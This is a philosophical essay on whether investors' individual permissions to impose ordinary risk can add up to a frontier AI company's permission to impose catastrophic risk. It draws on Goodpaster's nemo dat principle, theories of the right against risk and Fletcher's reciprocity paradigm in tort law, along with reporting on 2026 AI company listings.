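# Whether many people's permissions to impose ordinary risk can add up to permission for catastrophic risk

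## The question and the argument that raises it

A person who drives carefully to work exposes everyone along the road to a small chance of injury or death. Hardly anyone thinks she needs their consent. Philosophers and lawyers use the term *risk imposition* for exposing someone else to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. An *ordinary risk* is a small chance of harm from an everyday activity done with due care. Under common morality, people may impose ordinary risks without consent.

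Suppose millions of people own a company, most of them through a few shares or a retirement fund, and the company is building a technology that might kill everyone. Each owner, like the driver, may impose a little risk on strangers without asking them. Can the owners combine these small permissions to authorize the company to impose its enormous risk?

The technology is *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A *catastrophic risk* is a chance that a single event or process kills a very large number of people, up to all of humanity. People dispute how much of this risk frontier AI carries, but its developers do not call it harmless. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026, its chief executive Dario Amodei named the possible loss of control over increasingly powerful systems as one of the dangers, according to Hindustan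 Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He also promised to take as long over training and release as safety required. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran 2026) reports that advocacy organizations are suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. That allegation is little evidence of how big the risk is, but the question here requires only that the risk be too big for any one person to impose on his own account.

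A *permission* is the absence of a duty not to do something. It does not by itself include a power to authorize anyone else to do it. For example, a man may be free to let himself into his sister's house without being free to send his plumber. When one person acts on another's behalf, the first is the *agent* and the second is the *principal*.

### What investors can give to managers

The obvious reply to the question is that no investor may gamble with the survival of humanity, so no investor can tell a manager to do it for him. This reply relies on the business ethicist Kenneth Goodpaster's principle that investors cannot authorize managers to do what the investors could not rightly do themselves. In *Business Ethics and Stakeholder Analysis* (1991), Goodpaster made the principle part of a third approach to how managers should treat stakeholders, the people whom a company's decisions affect.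 He wanted to avoid both "business without ethics", which results if managers attend to stakeholders only as a means to profit, and "ethics without business", which results if they owe every stakeholder the same loyalty that they owe investors.

He abbreviated it NDP, for *nemo dat* principle, after the Latin maxim of property law *nemo dat quod non habet* ("no one gives what he does not have"). A thief who sells a bicycle cannot make the buyer its owner, because he never owned it. Similarly, an investor who has no right to poison a river cannot give that right to the manager of his chemical plant. Goodpaster suggested in a note that the idea might also apply well outside business, to clients and professionals in law, medicine, education, government and religion.

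The principle has held up better than the theory around it. John Boatright, another business ethicist, criticized Goodpaster's account of the dilemma, and Goodpaster and Holloran (1994) defended it in *In Defense of a Paradox*, arguing that some paradoxes are better preserved than resolved. One can side with Boatright and still think that hiring a manager to do something wrong does not make it permissible. Later work on agency supports this view. Mejia (2019), in *Weeding Out Flawed Versions of Shareholder Primacy*, distinguished "nonelective" obligations from discretionary ones, which leave a person some choice over how and when to fulfil them. He argued that agents must fulfil the nonelective obligations, but that the discretionary ones do not always pass from principal to agent. A duty not to expose strangers to grave danger seems clearly nonelective.

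Goodpaster's principle limits what each investor can give, but it doesn't cover what happens when a great many investors give at once. So although it seems to settle the matter against the company, it leaves room for the *pooling argument*, according to which many investors' permissions to impose ordinary risk combine into a company's permission to impose catastrophic risk. Each investor gives only the permission he has, which is to impose as much risk as a driver does, but millions of investors give it.

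Money already adds up in this way. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares, though very few of the buyers can have had a billion to spend. Each buyer paid only what he could afford, so nobody violated *nemo dat*, the rule that no one can give what he does not have. If permissions add up as money does, the obvious reply fails.

### The five premises

The argument is a reconstruction. Nobody seems to have defended it as a whole in print, although philosophers and lawyers have defended several of its parts for other purposes. Written out, it has five premises:

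1. Each person may impose ordinary risk on others without asking them.
2. Each person may have an agent use that permission for him.
3. Permissions that many people give to one agent add.
4. The sum is large enough to cover the risk of frontier AI development.
5. That risk is of a kind the permissions cover.

If all five are true, a company with enough investors is permitted to risk a catastrophe by developing frontier AI, without first asking the rest of humanity.

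A little notation makes the structure plainer. Let *r*₁ be the amount of risk that the first investor may impose on others, *r*₂ the amount for the second, and so on up to the last of *n* investors. Premises 2 and 3 together give the company an allowance

*R* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ

which comes to *n* times *r* if everyone's permission is the same size. Premise 4 is then the claim that *R* is at least as large as the risk of building frontier AI. The plus signs look innocent, but they carry premise 3, and anyone who starts from the formula has already granted it. The formula also assumes some common unit in which to count both a driver's risk and a developer's.

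Premise 1 is close to common sense, but people disagree about why it is true, and the reason matters because it could determine how far the permission extends. The legal scholar George Fletcher held that ordinary risks are permissible because people impose roughly equal risks on each other. If so, the permission may not cover unequal risks. The limit may be different if ordinary risks are permissible because everyone gains from a world in which people can drive.

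The plumber example shows that premise 2 can be false even if premise 1 is true. Premise 3 can also be false even if both of the others are true. Suppose a library lets every reader take one book home and send a friend to fetch it. A friend who comes for twenty readers may leave with twenty books. Suppose the library also lets every reader talk quietly at his desk. Nobody thinks a man who speaks for twenty readers may talk twenty times as loudly. Readers may use a go-between in both cases, but only the permission to borrow adds up. A defender of pooling has to show that permission to impose risk adds up in the same way.

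Premise 4 is about amount and premise 5 is about kind, and it is easy to confuse the two. A thousand bus tickets may cost more than a flight to Rome, but they don't entitle anyone to board the plane. Similarly, an objector can accept all the defender's figures and still deny that any amount of permission to drive has anything to do with permission to endanger the species.

Goodpaster's own method makes the pooling argument look more natural than it otherwise might. In *Times of Insight*, Goodpaster (2022) described a strategy he had followed throughout his career, which he named the Principle of Moral Projection. Plato studied justice in the city in order to find it in the soul, whereas Goodpaster worked out what responsibility is in a single person and then applied the result to the corporation. The pooling argument also moves from the individual to the organization, in this case from the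 driver to the company. But Goodpaster was projecting conscience, and nobody thinks a company's conscience doubles when its number of shareholders doubles. The pooling argument projects permissions and also multiplies them, and moral projection doesn't justify the multiplication.

### The case for taking it seriously

Ten thousand savers buy a bus company. Any of them might have driven a car instead, which would have put pedestrians at a small risk. The company runs several hundred buses for thirty years, and one of them is nearly certain to kill somebody in that time, however good the drivers are. No single saver could claim permission to impose that much risk. Yet few people would conclude that the company wrongs every pedestrian in the city by operating. It has a larger permission than any of its owners has. According to the pooling argument, the owners brought their individual permissions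 to the company along with their money, and those permissions add up to the larger one.

People can pool authority, just as they can pool money. Shareholders who cannot attend a company's annual meeting sign proxies. One person may collect thousands of these and cast all the votes together, and nobody objects that one person should have only one vote.

Society also tolerates a large total amount of risk when many people each impose a little. Governments know that many people will die on the roads next year. They could prevent most of those deaths by banning cars or limiting them to walking pace, but they do neither. So an objector cannot call a large amount of risk intolerable just because it is large. The defender of pooling asks why it should matter morally that the small risks now come through one company.

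This is a real challenge. Anyone who rejects the conclusion needs to explain the bus company's permission in a way that does not also give permission to the AI developer. Perhaps the company's permission comes from a public license, or from the benefit that pedestrians themselves get from having buses, and does not depend on the savers' private permissions at all. If so, the bus company is no evidence for premise 3. The example establishes that a company may sometimes impose more risk than any one owner could, but it does not establish why.

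### Whether shareholders are the managers' principals

All of this treats shareholders as principals and managers as their agents, a view many business ethicists reject. In *Shareholder Primacy and Deontology*, von Kriegstein (2015) examined the main reasons for thinking that managers owe shareholders a special loyalty and found most of them inadequate.

He argued that the appeal to ownership begs the question. To own something is to hold a bundle of rights, and the bundles differ. A car's owner can drive it away, but a shareholder cannot carry off the company's equipment or liquidate the company by withdrawing his funds. The dispute is over whether the shareholder's bundle includes a right to the managers' exclusive loyalty, and calling him an owner does not settle it. The appeal to contract is no stronger, because executives' employment contracts and corporate charters seldom mention maximizing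 profit, and American courts, which give directors wide latitude under the business judgment rule, almost never read such a promise into them.

Alexei Marcoux had argued instead that shareholders are vulnerable because they give up control to managers and know less than managers do about what is going on, and that managers therefore owe them a duty of loyalty, as doctors owe patients. Von Kriegstein replied that the same reasoning would make it immoral for a company to sign an incomplete contract with anyone other than a shareholder, and companies do that all the time without wronging anybody. The "best (and last) hope" he left for the shareholder view was the claim that everyone, shareholder or not, does better when managers serve shareholders.

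Supporters of the pooling argument would have trouble relying on that last defense. If managers should act for shareholders only because the arrangement is good for everyone, it is hard to see how it could authorize them to put everyone at risk of death. Still, to assess the pooling argument on its own terms, we will assume from here on that shareholders are the managers' principals. If the argument fails even then, its failure does not depend on the dispute over what corporations are for.

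### Who owns the frontier developers

As of December 2026, it is roughly accurate to describe a frontier developer as having millions of owners, though there are important exceptions. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have long been publicly traded. SpaceX, which builds the Grok models, went public in June in an offering that eventually raised $85.7 billion, according to Moran. Many people own shares in such companies without having chosen them. An index fund buys shares of every company on a published list, and pension funds put their members' savings into index funds or buy the same shares directly. A nurse with a workplace pension may well own a small stake in three or four AI developers without being able to name any of them.

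Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on Thursday, November 19. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, and they opened at $111.50, which valued the company at around $2 trillion. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company had set aside up to 20 percent of the offering for retail investors (private individuals buying for themselves). According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the shares could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, at which point funds that track the index would have to buy them.

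OpenAI is still private. Before Anthropic's listing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he expected the company to be ready for its own in 2027. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026) reported that existing investors, including the Japanese group SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, were in talks to invest more. By December 1 OpenAI had moved the listing to the first half of 2027. It had also cut the private round it was seeking to at most $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). But SoftBank trades on the Tokyo exchange, so some of OpenAI's ownership is already spread among people who have never dealt with OpenAI.

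Anthropic's ownership is less dispersed than the size of its offering suggests. The Tech Portal valued the company's outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, so the $81.3 billion offering was only about 7 percent of them, and the retail portion was at most 1.5 percent. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion.

Control is even more concentrated. The seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust. A defender of pooling can answer that authorizing someone is different from directing him, since a client may sign a power of attorney and then say nothing for years. But the client can revoke that power, while an Anthropic shareholder who changes his mind can only sell his share to someone else, and the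 company carries on as before.

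## Why people may impose some risks on others without asking

The limits of the investors' permissions to impose ordinary risk depend on why they have them, so it would help to know the reason before adding the permissions up. For example, a man who parks in his neighbor's driveway because the neighbor is abroad has to move his car when the neighbor comes home, but he could leave it there if he were renting the space.

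### A right against risk

People have a right that others not injure or kill them. Do they also have a right that others not endanger them?

It is hard to believe that people have no right against being put at risk. Suppose a man creeps up on a sleeping stranger with a revolver that has one bullet in it, spins the cylinder, aims at the stranger's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the stranger sleeps through it and never finds out. If people had no right against risk, the man would seem to have infringed no right of the stranger's, since the stranger suffered no harm. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, points out that the act looks just like a rights infringement. No amount of enjoyment could justify it, a bystander could use extreme force to prevent it, and the state could punish the man severely even though nobody got hurt.

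If people have a right against every risk, that right seems to forbid ordinary acts as well as the roulette. This is the problem of universal prohibition. Smith's example is making toast, which has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills the person next door. *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* makes a similar point about pollution. Smoke eventually comes down somewhere and might irritate someone's skin, so if owning one's body gave complete protection against trivial infringements, nobody could light a fire without the consent of everyone the smoke might reach.

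McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, accepts the right against every risk but denies that it forbids very much, because he thinks rights aren't absolute. If a man suddenly needs a drug to save his life, and the only supply belongs to a neighbor who is away on vacation, he may take some. He does nothing wrong, though he infringes her right and so has to make it up to her afterwards. Following Judith Thomson, McCarthy holds that people may infringe a right if the good that results sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds it.

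McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability. A 10 percent chance of a ten-unit harm is as great a burden as a 1 percent chance of a hundred-unit harm or a certain one-unit harm. On his view, the greater the burden, the stronger the reason needed to impose it. An ordinary drive burdens each pedestrian so little that almost any reason for making it is good enough. Speeding needs a better reason, such as a critically injured passenger. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation burdens her so much that, in normal circumstances, no amount of good would justify it without her consent.

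The scale also explains why drivers needn't ask. McCarthy thinks people ought to seek consent before they infringe a right, unless seeking it would be unduly onerous, and a driver can't realistically ask everyone she might pass. Even though she needn't ask, the good of her drive still has to outweigh the burden.

One of McCarthy's examples is a hard case for the sliding scale. A man drives in the country every Sunday for pleasure, which puts Jones, who lives near the road, at a one-in-a-million risk of death. Suppose the man would get just as much pleasure from playing Russian roulette on Jones with a million-chambered gun. The burden on Jones and the good to the man are the same in both cases, yet many people would permit only the drive. McCarthy suggests that this is because the man would intend to impose the risk by playing roulette, but merely foresees it when he drives.

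Smith's reply to this is convincing. Suppose a man's toaster is broken, and somebody offers him a slice of toast if he will play the roulette. He wants only the toast, not to endanger anyone, but this hardly makes his conduct any better. Now suppose another man doesn't want toast and runs his toaster only because it puts his neighbor at a tiny risk. He is a nasty character, but the neighbor may not break his fingers to stop him.

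Most of the sliding scale still holds even though the appeal to intentions fails. On McCarthy's view, people may impose small risks because their activities do some good, so a person's permission to impose risk depends on what he intends to do with it.

### Net social benefit

Governments mostly use a simpler rule. The legal scholar Barbara Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, describes the standard answer in modern administration as some form of cost-benefit calculation. Add up what everyone can expect to gain from an activity, add up what everyone can expect to lose, and permit the activity if the gains are larger. If *b* is each person's benefit, *h* the harm she might suffer and *p* its probability, the condition for *n* people is

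*b*₁ + … + *b*ₙ > *p*₁*h*₁ + … + *p*ₙ*h*ₙ

Driving at a moderate speed presumably passes this test, but driving at twice that speed may not. Fried treats the same activity at two levels of precaution as two different acts. The rule therefore permits people to drive only if they take a certain amount of care, and it requires more care as precautions become easier to take.

The main objection is that the rule fails to respect the separateness of persons. A pedestrian who dies gets nothing from the minutes that thousands of drivers saved, even if those minutes were worth more in total than her life. With enough drivers, this could be true even if each saved only a few seconds. Similarly, if a hundred million people would enjoy watching the roulette on television and their pleasure counts, the sum may well favor the broadcast.

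Fried sets aside cases like the broadcast because she is interested in socially productive activities, and she thinks almost everyone would prohibit conduct with no benefits that society is willing to count. That is reasonable for her purposes, but it means somebody must decide which benefits count before anyone adds them up. She accepts the trade in the pedestrian's case because she thinks any workable rule for everyday risks will sometimes let small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one.

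However, if net benefit is what justifies imposing a risk, investors' permissions are irrelevant to the pooling argument. A company may then build a technology if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms, and not if the harms are greater, whether it has one owner or ten million.

### A threshold

Perhaps making toast doesn't infringe anyone's rights because the risk to others is too small. On this view, people have a right only against risks above some level, and others may impose smaller risks on them for any reason or none.

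Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, looked for the level and could not find it. He considered a lower cutoff for worse harms, so that an act violates someone's rights if its expected harm (probability times size) reaches a certain value. But in the natural-rights tradition he was defending, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, which suggests that the value can't be more than a penny. If death is as bad as losing $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death is as bad as losing a penny, so making toast would again violate someone's rights. Nozick allowed that a theory might draw the line by something other than probability, but he said that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory one.

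If imposing any risk of death below a fixed threshold were permissible, people could play Russian roulette on others as long as they made the odds of death low enough. Smith supposes a threshold of one in 500,000. A man puts a bullet in one of 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, mixes them up, picks one, points it at a sleeper's head and pulls the trigger. The chance of death is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but people would still be entitled to stop him.

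Thresholds also encourage people to spread risks around. In an example of McCarthy's, Smith wants to get rid of a noxious chemical without paying for safe disposal. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbor faces a one-in-100,000 risk of death. If he dumps it in the river, a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk. If the threshold lies between these figures, only dumping it in the pond infringes a right, so he has a moral reason to choose the river. Yet dumping it in the river can be expected to kill one person, and if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one person dies is nearly two in three.

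McCarthy thinks the river is worse because the rights of the million people somehow combine into a stronger moral constraint, which they couldn't do if a one-in-a-million risk infringed no right. He admits that philosophers understand little about how rights combine. But in his example, it is the claims of the people in danger that add up, and they count against the man who endangers them.

Nozick noted that acts by many different people can be frightening together even when each is too safe to frighten anyone. Banning all of them would be needlessly strict, since people could do some of them without ill effects. But someone would have to decide which ones to allow, and Nozick did not see how people could make such decisions without a central authority. So whether a person may do something that is harmless by itself can depend on how many others are already doing it.

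Smith's own proposal keeps a threshold but bases it on how *abnormal* a harm would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need, rather than on how probable it is. If a neighbor died because someone made toast, people would look for an explanation such as faulty wiring, a gas leak or a missing smoke alarm. If someone played Russian roulette on a sleeper and the sleeper died, no special explanation would be needed, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and no chamber is less normal than another, however many there are. Smith argues that people have a right against risks of harm that would be a fairly normal result of someone's action. This right covers every kind of roulette but not making toast.

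Smith's account handles the revolver cases better than anything in McCarthy. It also removes the advantage of spreading a risk across many people. If harm to someone in a group is a normal outcome, so is harm to at least one particular member, because the harm has to happen to a particular person. Smith says less about why people should have a right against normal harms in particular. He suggests that a person is less than fully responsible for harm that would not happen without a gas leak. But some harms are probable even though each would need a special explanation, and he allows that people may also have a right against high probabilities of harm.

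### Fair exchange

A driver endangers pedestrians, but she is sometimes a pedestrian herself, and most pedestrians also drive. Perhaps she is allowed to endanger them because the arrangement benefits all of them. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that others may expose a person to a risk if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. George Fletcher's appeal to roughly equal risks is a related idea, as is the legal philosopher Charles Fried's risk pool, which people contribute to and draw on.

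Hansson's condition is stricter than requiring a net social benefit, because the system has to benefit the same person it endangers. Under this condition, the rest of the country's need for copper doesn't justify the risk a smelter imposes on a village downwind. But each risk doesn't have to benefit the person exposed to it. A pedestrian benefits from living where people can drive to the dentist, even though she gains nothing from a particular stranger's trip.

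Nozick thought such exchanges reasonable but not perfectly fair. He considered three policies for a risky act: prohibit it, permit it if the actor compensates anyone he hurts, or permit it if he compensates everyone he puts at risk. He thought paying for each risk would be fairer than exchanging risks but would require enormous bookkeeping. So people exchange risks instead, and some lose by it, such as a child who is killed by a car before ever having the chance to drive. Nozick didn't think it helped much that every adult driver had once been a child in the same danger.

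Promising to pay for any damage may not avoid the problem of exchange. Fried complains that writers on harm often confuse whether someone may do a dangerous thing with who should pay if it goes wrong. Nozick treated these questions separately and concluded that a society may prohibit frightening acts even if the people who commit them would compensate their victims. He imagined a man who hears that a neighbor slipped, broke his arm and collected $2,000, and who thinks the neighbor was lucky. If somebody then told this man, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I'll give you $2,000," he would spend the month jumping at noises. If a society allowed such acts, people whose arms were never broken would be frightened too, and nobody would compensate them.

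Compensation is even harder to pay when the victim dies. Nozick suggested that people could sell, while alive, the right to any compensation that would be due if someone killed them. This might work for car accidents, but not for a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to pay or collect.

Nozick permitted some dangerous acts in return for compensation, which meant restricting the rights those acts infringe. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, treats Nozick's reliance on restricted rather than absolute natural rights as a central problem with his defense of the minimal state.

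Nozick also thought that those protected by a prohibition sometimes owe compensation to those it restricts. A society that forbids an epileptic to drive should make up for the disadvantage, perhaps by helping with taxi fares, because driving is a normal and important part of nearly everyone's life. But residents who stop a manufacturer from using an efficient but very risky process owe him nothing for his lost profits. Nozick saw that this contrast depends on how one describes the activity, since using the dangerous process is also a way of earning a living, which nearly everyone does. Defenders of the pooling argument will want to use the broad description, but the same reasoning would make Russian roulette count as a normal activity because it is a way of having fun.

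### Justifiability to each person

Another approach relies on whether the person in danger could reasonably object, rather than on an exchange. According to T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism*, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that someone could reasonably reject. Deciding whether a principle can be reasonably rejected involves comparing individual people's complaints one at a time. A thousand people's mild headaches never add up to a complaint as strong as one person's death, because no single person suffers all thousand headaches.

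Whether a risk seems justified can depend on whether people's complaints are assessed before or after the outcome is known. Suppose a town of 1,000 people wants to build a bridge that will save each of them time worth 3 units of well-being but kill one of them, a loss of 1,000 units. An *ex ante* assessment, which looks at each person's prospects before the outcome is known, favors the bridge. If the danger is evenly spread, each resident has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000 units, an expected loss of 1, so her prospects improve by 2. An *ex post* assessment, which looks at what happens to the person who dies, counts strongly against the bridge. She loses 997 units overall, whereas nobody would have been worse off by more than 3 without it.

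Barbara Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that neither standpoint gives contractualists what they want. Scanlon and many of his followers favored the ex post standpoint. But almost every useful activity eventually kills someone, and few people would agree to certain death so that others could avoid chicken pox or watch the World Cup without interruption. If the victim can always reject the principle, almost every useful activity is prohibited. Ex ante, nobody in the town objects to the bridge, but then the contractualist reaches the same answer as the cost-benefit analyst. A prospect worth 2 units to each of 1,000 people totals 2,000, which is also the result of adding up the benefits and subtracting the death.

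Fried makes a similar complaint about tort theorists who reject cost-benefit analysis. They say that conduct is wrongful if it harms someone in breach of a duty of care, but most of them don't say how much care the duty requires. She argues that those who do say end up with something that looks very much like cost-benefit analysis.

In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), Aaron James replied to Fried that contractualists can judge risks ex ante without sliding into aggregation, because a principle must still be justifiable to each person separately. Suppose the danger from the bridge instead falls entirely on ten people who live beside the site, each of whom has a one-in-ten chance of being the one who dies. Each of the ten now expects to lose 100 units and gain 3, a net loss of 97, while the other 990 people still expect to gain 3 each. The total is still 2,000 (2,970 less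 970). A cost-benefit analyst who cares only about the total has no reason to prefer the first bridge to the second, but each of the ten has a much stronger complaint against the second bridge than anyone else has against going without it.

Fried grants that contractualism and aggregation can differ if some people face more of the danger than others. She thinks such cases are exceptions for bodily harm, because usually nobody knows enough about who is at special risk. So James can keep the two methods distinct, but the distinction may not affect what people are permitted to do in much of everyday life. It matters more if the people who profit from an activity are not the people it endangers.

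Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk*, and Rahul Kumar, in *Risking and Wronging*, also discuss the ex ante approach, on which a person exposed to a risk has a complaint whose strength depends on how likely the harm is. Smith objects that this approach still faces the revolver problem, because if only probability counts, a sleeping person has no stronger complaint against someone playing Russian roulette on them, at low enough risk, than against a neighbor using a toaster.

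### Whether people can save up a permission

In the pooling argument, each investor's permission is a number, *r*, that he owns much as he owns the money in his bank account. The amount in the account doesn't depend on what he plans to spend it on, and it is still there if he doesn't spend it. Most of the grounds for imposing risk don't give him a permission of this kind.

| Ground of the permission | What a driver's permission depends on | Is it a fixed personal quantity that she could save up and give away? |
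|---|---|---|
| Net social benefit | How much good the drive does, compared with the harm it risks | No. It changes with the purpose and the available precautions, and if she stays at home there is no benefit to justify any risk. |
| A threshold | Whether the risk to others stays below a certain level | Almost. The level is the same for everyone and doesn't depend on her reasons, but what she doesn't use today is not available tomorrow. |
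| Fair exchange | Whether her driving belongs to an equitable practice that benefits the people it endangers | No. She has a place in the practice, and it gives her no allowance for risks outside it. |
| Justifiability to each person | What the people at risk could reasonably reject, given their prospects and the alternatives | No. It depends on their complaints as well as her wishes, and a new activity needs a new justification. |

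The threshold view is therefore the defender's best option, since it at least lets every investor impose the same definite amount of risk for any reason. But if Nozick is right about frightening totals, even that amount may shrink as more people use theirs. And if Smith is right to measure risk by abnormality, the amounts don't add in the ordinary way. A fatal fire would be no more normal a result if a thousand people made toast than if one person did.

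Even if people may impose any risk below a fixed probability, it is hard to see how someone could save up the unused part of that allowance. A speed limit is also a fixed number that applies to every driver, and a man who has driven at 20 miles an hour all week still may not drive at 140 on Sunday.

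## Reciprocal and non-reciprocal risk in tort theory

The best-known version of the fair-exchange view comes from Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), which tries to explain when tort law may make an injurer pay damages to the person he injured. Courts use two kinds of rule. Under *negligence*, an injurer pays only if he was careless. Under *strict liability*, which courts apply to blasting and a few other activities, he pays even if he was careful. Fletcher thought lawyers had misunderstood the disagreement between these rules. They tended to treat the two as opposites, and to think that negligence had brought morality into the law when it became the dominant rule in the nineteenth century.

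### The two paradigms

Anyone who lives near other people has to put up with some danger from them. Fletcher calls these dangers background risks. Courts need a way to separate them from risks that violate somebody's interests, and Fletcher describes two, which he calls paradigms.

A judge who follows the *paradigm of reasonableness* decides the lawsuit by the cost-benefit rule. Suppose a streetcar company knows that its cars occasionally jump the tracks. Better rails would prevent this but would mean much higher fares, so the judge may decide that preventing the occasional accident isn't worth the higher fares and deny the victim compensation. Fletcher asks why the passengers should benefit at the victim's expense.

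A judge who follows the *paradigm of reciprocity* looks only at the two parties. The victim is entitled to compensation if the defendant hurt him through a *non-reciprocal risk*, meaning one greater in degree or different in kind from what the victim imposed in return. If they imposed *reciprocal risks* on each other, roughly equal and of a similar kind, the victim bears his own loss. The value of the defendant's activity to everyone else doesn't matter. (Fletcher's own formula is "greater in degree *and* different in order", but he also counts careless driving among careful drivers as non-reciprocal, and that is only greater in degree.)

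The paradigms often lead to the same result. If two careful drivers collide, neither owes the other anything. One judge might say this is because ordinary driving is good for society, and another might say it is because each driver endangered the other equally.

Fletcher's paradigm of reciprocity rests on a principle he modelled on John Rawls's principle of equal liberty. Under this principle, everyone has a right to "the maximum amount of security compatible with a like security for everyone else". People must bear the background risks without compensation, but anyone harmed by an additional risk can claim damages from the person who created it.

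Whether that person should pay is a separate question, because he may have an excuse. In a 1941 New York case, a cab driver with a gunman on his running board jumped out of the moving cab while pedestrians were all around. He put them in more danger than they put him in, but it would be harsh to demand that he stay at the wheel. Fletcher thinks such an excuse protects the driver without cancelling the pedestrian's right. If society had an insurance fund for accident victims, an injured pedestrian might have a better claim on it than someone hurt by a background risk.

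### Aircraft, a reservoir and a dock

Fletcher's simplest example is flying. Two aircraft in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so if they collide, neither owner can recover unless the other was negligent. But people asleep in their houses don't endanger the plane overhead, so if it crashes into a house, the airline should pay even if the pilot made no mistake. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, had recently come to the same view. It had first proposed strict liability only for abnormal flying, then extended it to all flying at its next session.

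George Fletcher spends longer on two old cases that seem unrelated. One is *Rylands v. Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. A man had a reservoir built on his land, and the water broke through into an abandoned shaft and flooded a coal mine operated by his neighbor, the Fletcher in the case's name. The contractors had been careless, but the landowner had not, and he was not responsible for their carelessness. He had to pay anyway, because Lord Cairns considered a reservoir a "non-natural" use of the land. George Fletcher takes this to mean that the reservoir exposed the miners to a danger that was not part of their way of life and that they had no reason to tolerate.

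In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock during a two-day storm. Putting to sea would have been foolhardy, and an earlier case had recognized a captain's right to take shelter at another man's dock without consent. The ship battered the dock and did $500 in damage. The Minnesota court agreed that the captain had acted reasonably but still made the shipowner pay.

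Mooring a ship to a dock is an ordinary use of both, so Cairns's reasoning would not explain *Vincent*. According to Fletcher, the reservoir and the ship each created a danger of a different order from any the victim created in return. He tests this by supposing that the reservoir had been in textile country, where everyone had mills and dams, or that two captains had tied up to one buoy in rough weather. The mill owners would then have threatened each other with flooding, and the captains would have threatened each other with scraped paint. Strict liability would achieve little in these cases, since each party would only be exchanging a risk of being harmed for a risk of being sued.

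### Communities of risk

The same comparison explains negligence if one chooses the right background risks. A family dog puts the neighbors at some risk, but their own pets, children and friends create small risks too. Keeping the dog is therefore reciprocal relative to the community as a whole, while bringing an unruly horse into the city is not.

Driving is more dangerous than keeping a dog, but drivers impose that danger on each other. They form a smaller community with a higher level of shared danger, and a driver in it owes other drivers nothing for an accident unless he exceeded the normal level by driving carelessly. Fletcher adds that careless driving may be reciprocal within a still smaller community of careless drivers. He uses this to explain why courts traditionally let a careless victim recover nothing from a careless defendant.

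Fletcher's account of non-reciprocal risk covers even deliberate attacks, though a little awkwardly. When a landlord lunges at a tenant with a pair of pliers, Fletcher says, the attack is a rapid acceleration of risk aimed at one person, far greater than any risk the tenant imposes on the landlord.

These communities overlap, and Fletcher knew this caused a problem. Suppose a driver hits a man walking to his own parked car. The man is endangering nobody at that moment, but five minutes later he would have been endangering pedestrians. Fletcher left the case open and mentioned in a note that Charles Fried's risk pool lets risks at different times offset each other.

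The pooling argument is stronger if risks imposed at different times can offset each other, because an investor's past or future driving might then count today. But even then, the risks would balance only between people who endanger each other, so a man who has never driven would not owe it to the other villagers to accept the risk of a new machine.

### Reciprocity as the victim's waiver

Fletcher argues that it matters to a victim's claim that he was endangering the defendant, because by taking part in a higher-risk activity the victim has waived some of his own security, so a court that denies him damages is holding him to that waiver.

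The waiver is an odd one, because most drivers have never thought about it or been asked to agree to it. Fletcher says only that courts *interpret* the two parties' conduct this way. That interpretation is fairly natural for two people who both chose to drive on an icy morning, but much less so for a toddler, or for a man who has to drive because his town has no buses.

The waiver view poses a problem for anyone who wants to pool permissions. If people have to bear ordinary risks without redress because they have waived some of their own security, an investor has no separate permission to give a company. A million investors can each waive some of their own security, but a neighbor who owns no shares has waived only what he waived by driving, keeping a dog and so on, and he waives nothing more when the investors form a company.

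### Compensation and permission

Fletcher's theory is about who should be compensated, not what people may do. He says that a violation of the right to equal security does not mean that the victim should be able to stop the activity or that the state should punish it. Society may often need to distribute risk unequally. If an activity is useful, he would let it continue and make those responsible pay for the injuries, "taxing, but not prohibiting" it.

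In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970), for example, dust from a cement plant was damaging the neighbors' property. Fletcher approves of the New York court's decision to determine the plant's liability by the parties' rights, without considering the general welfare. The court did consider economic effects when deciding whether to close the plant, and it let the plant keep running if it compensated the neighbors. If having to pay would ruin a useful business, Fletcher would rather have the public subsidize the business or compensate the victims than leave the victims with nothing.

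So an objector can't cite Fletcher to argue that a company's risk is impermissible simply because it is non-reciprocal, since pilots may fly over houses even though this imposes a non-reciprocal risk on the people below.

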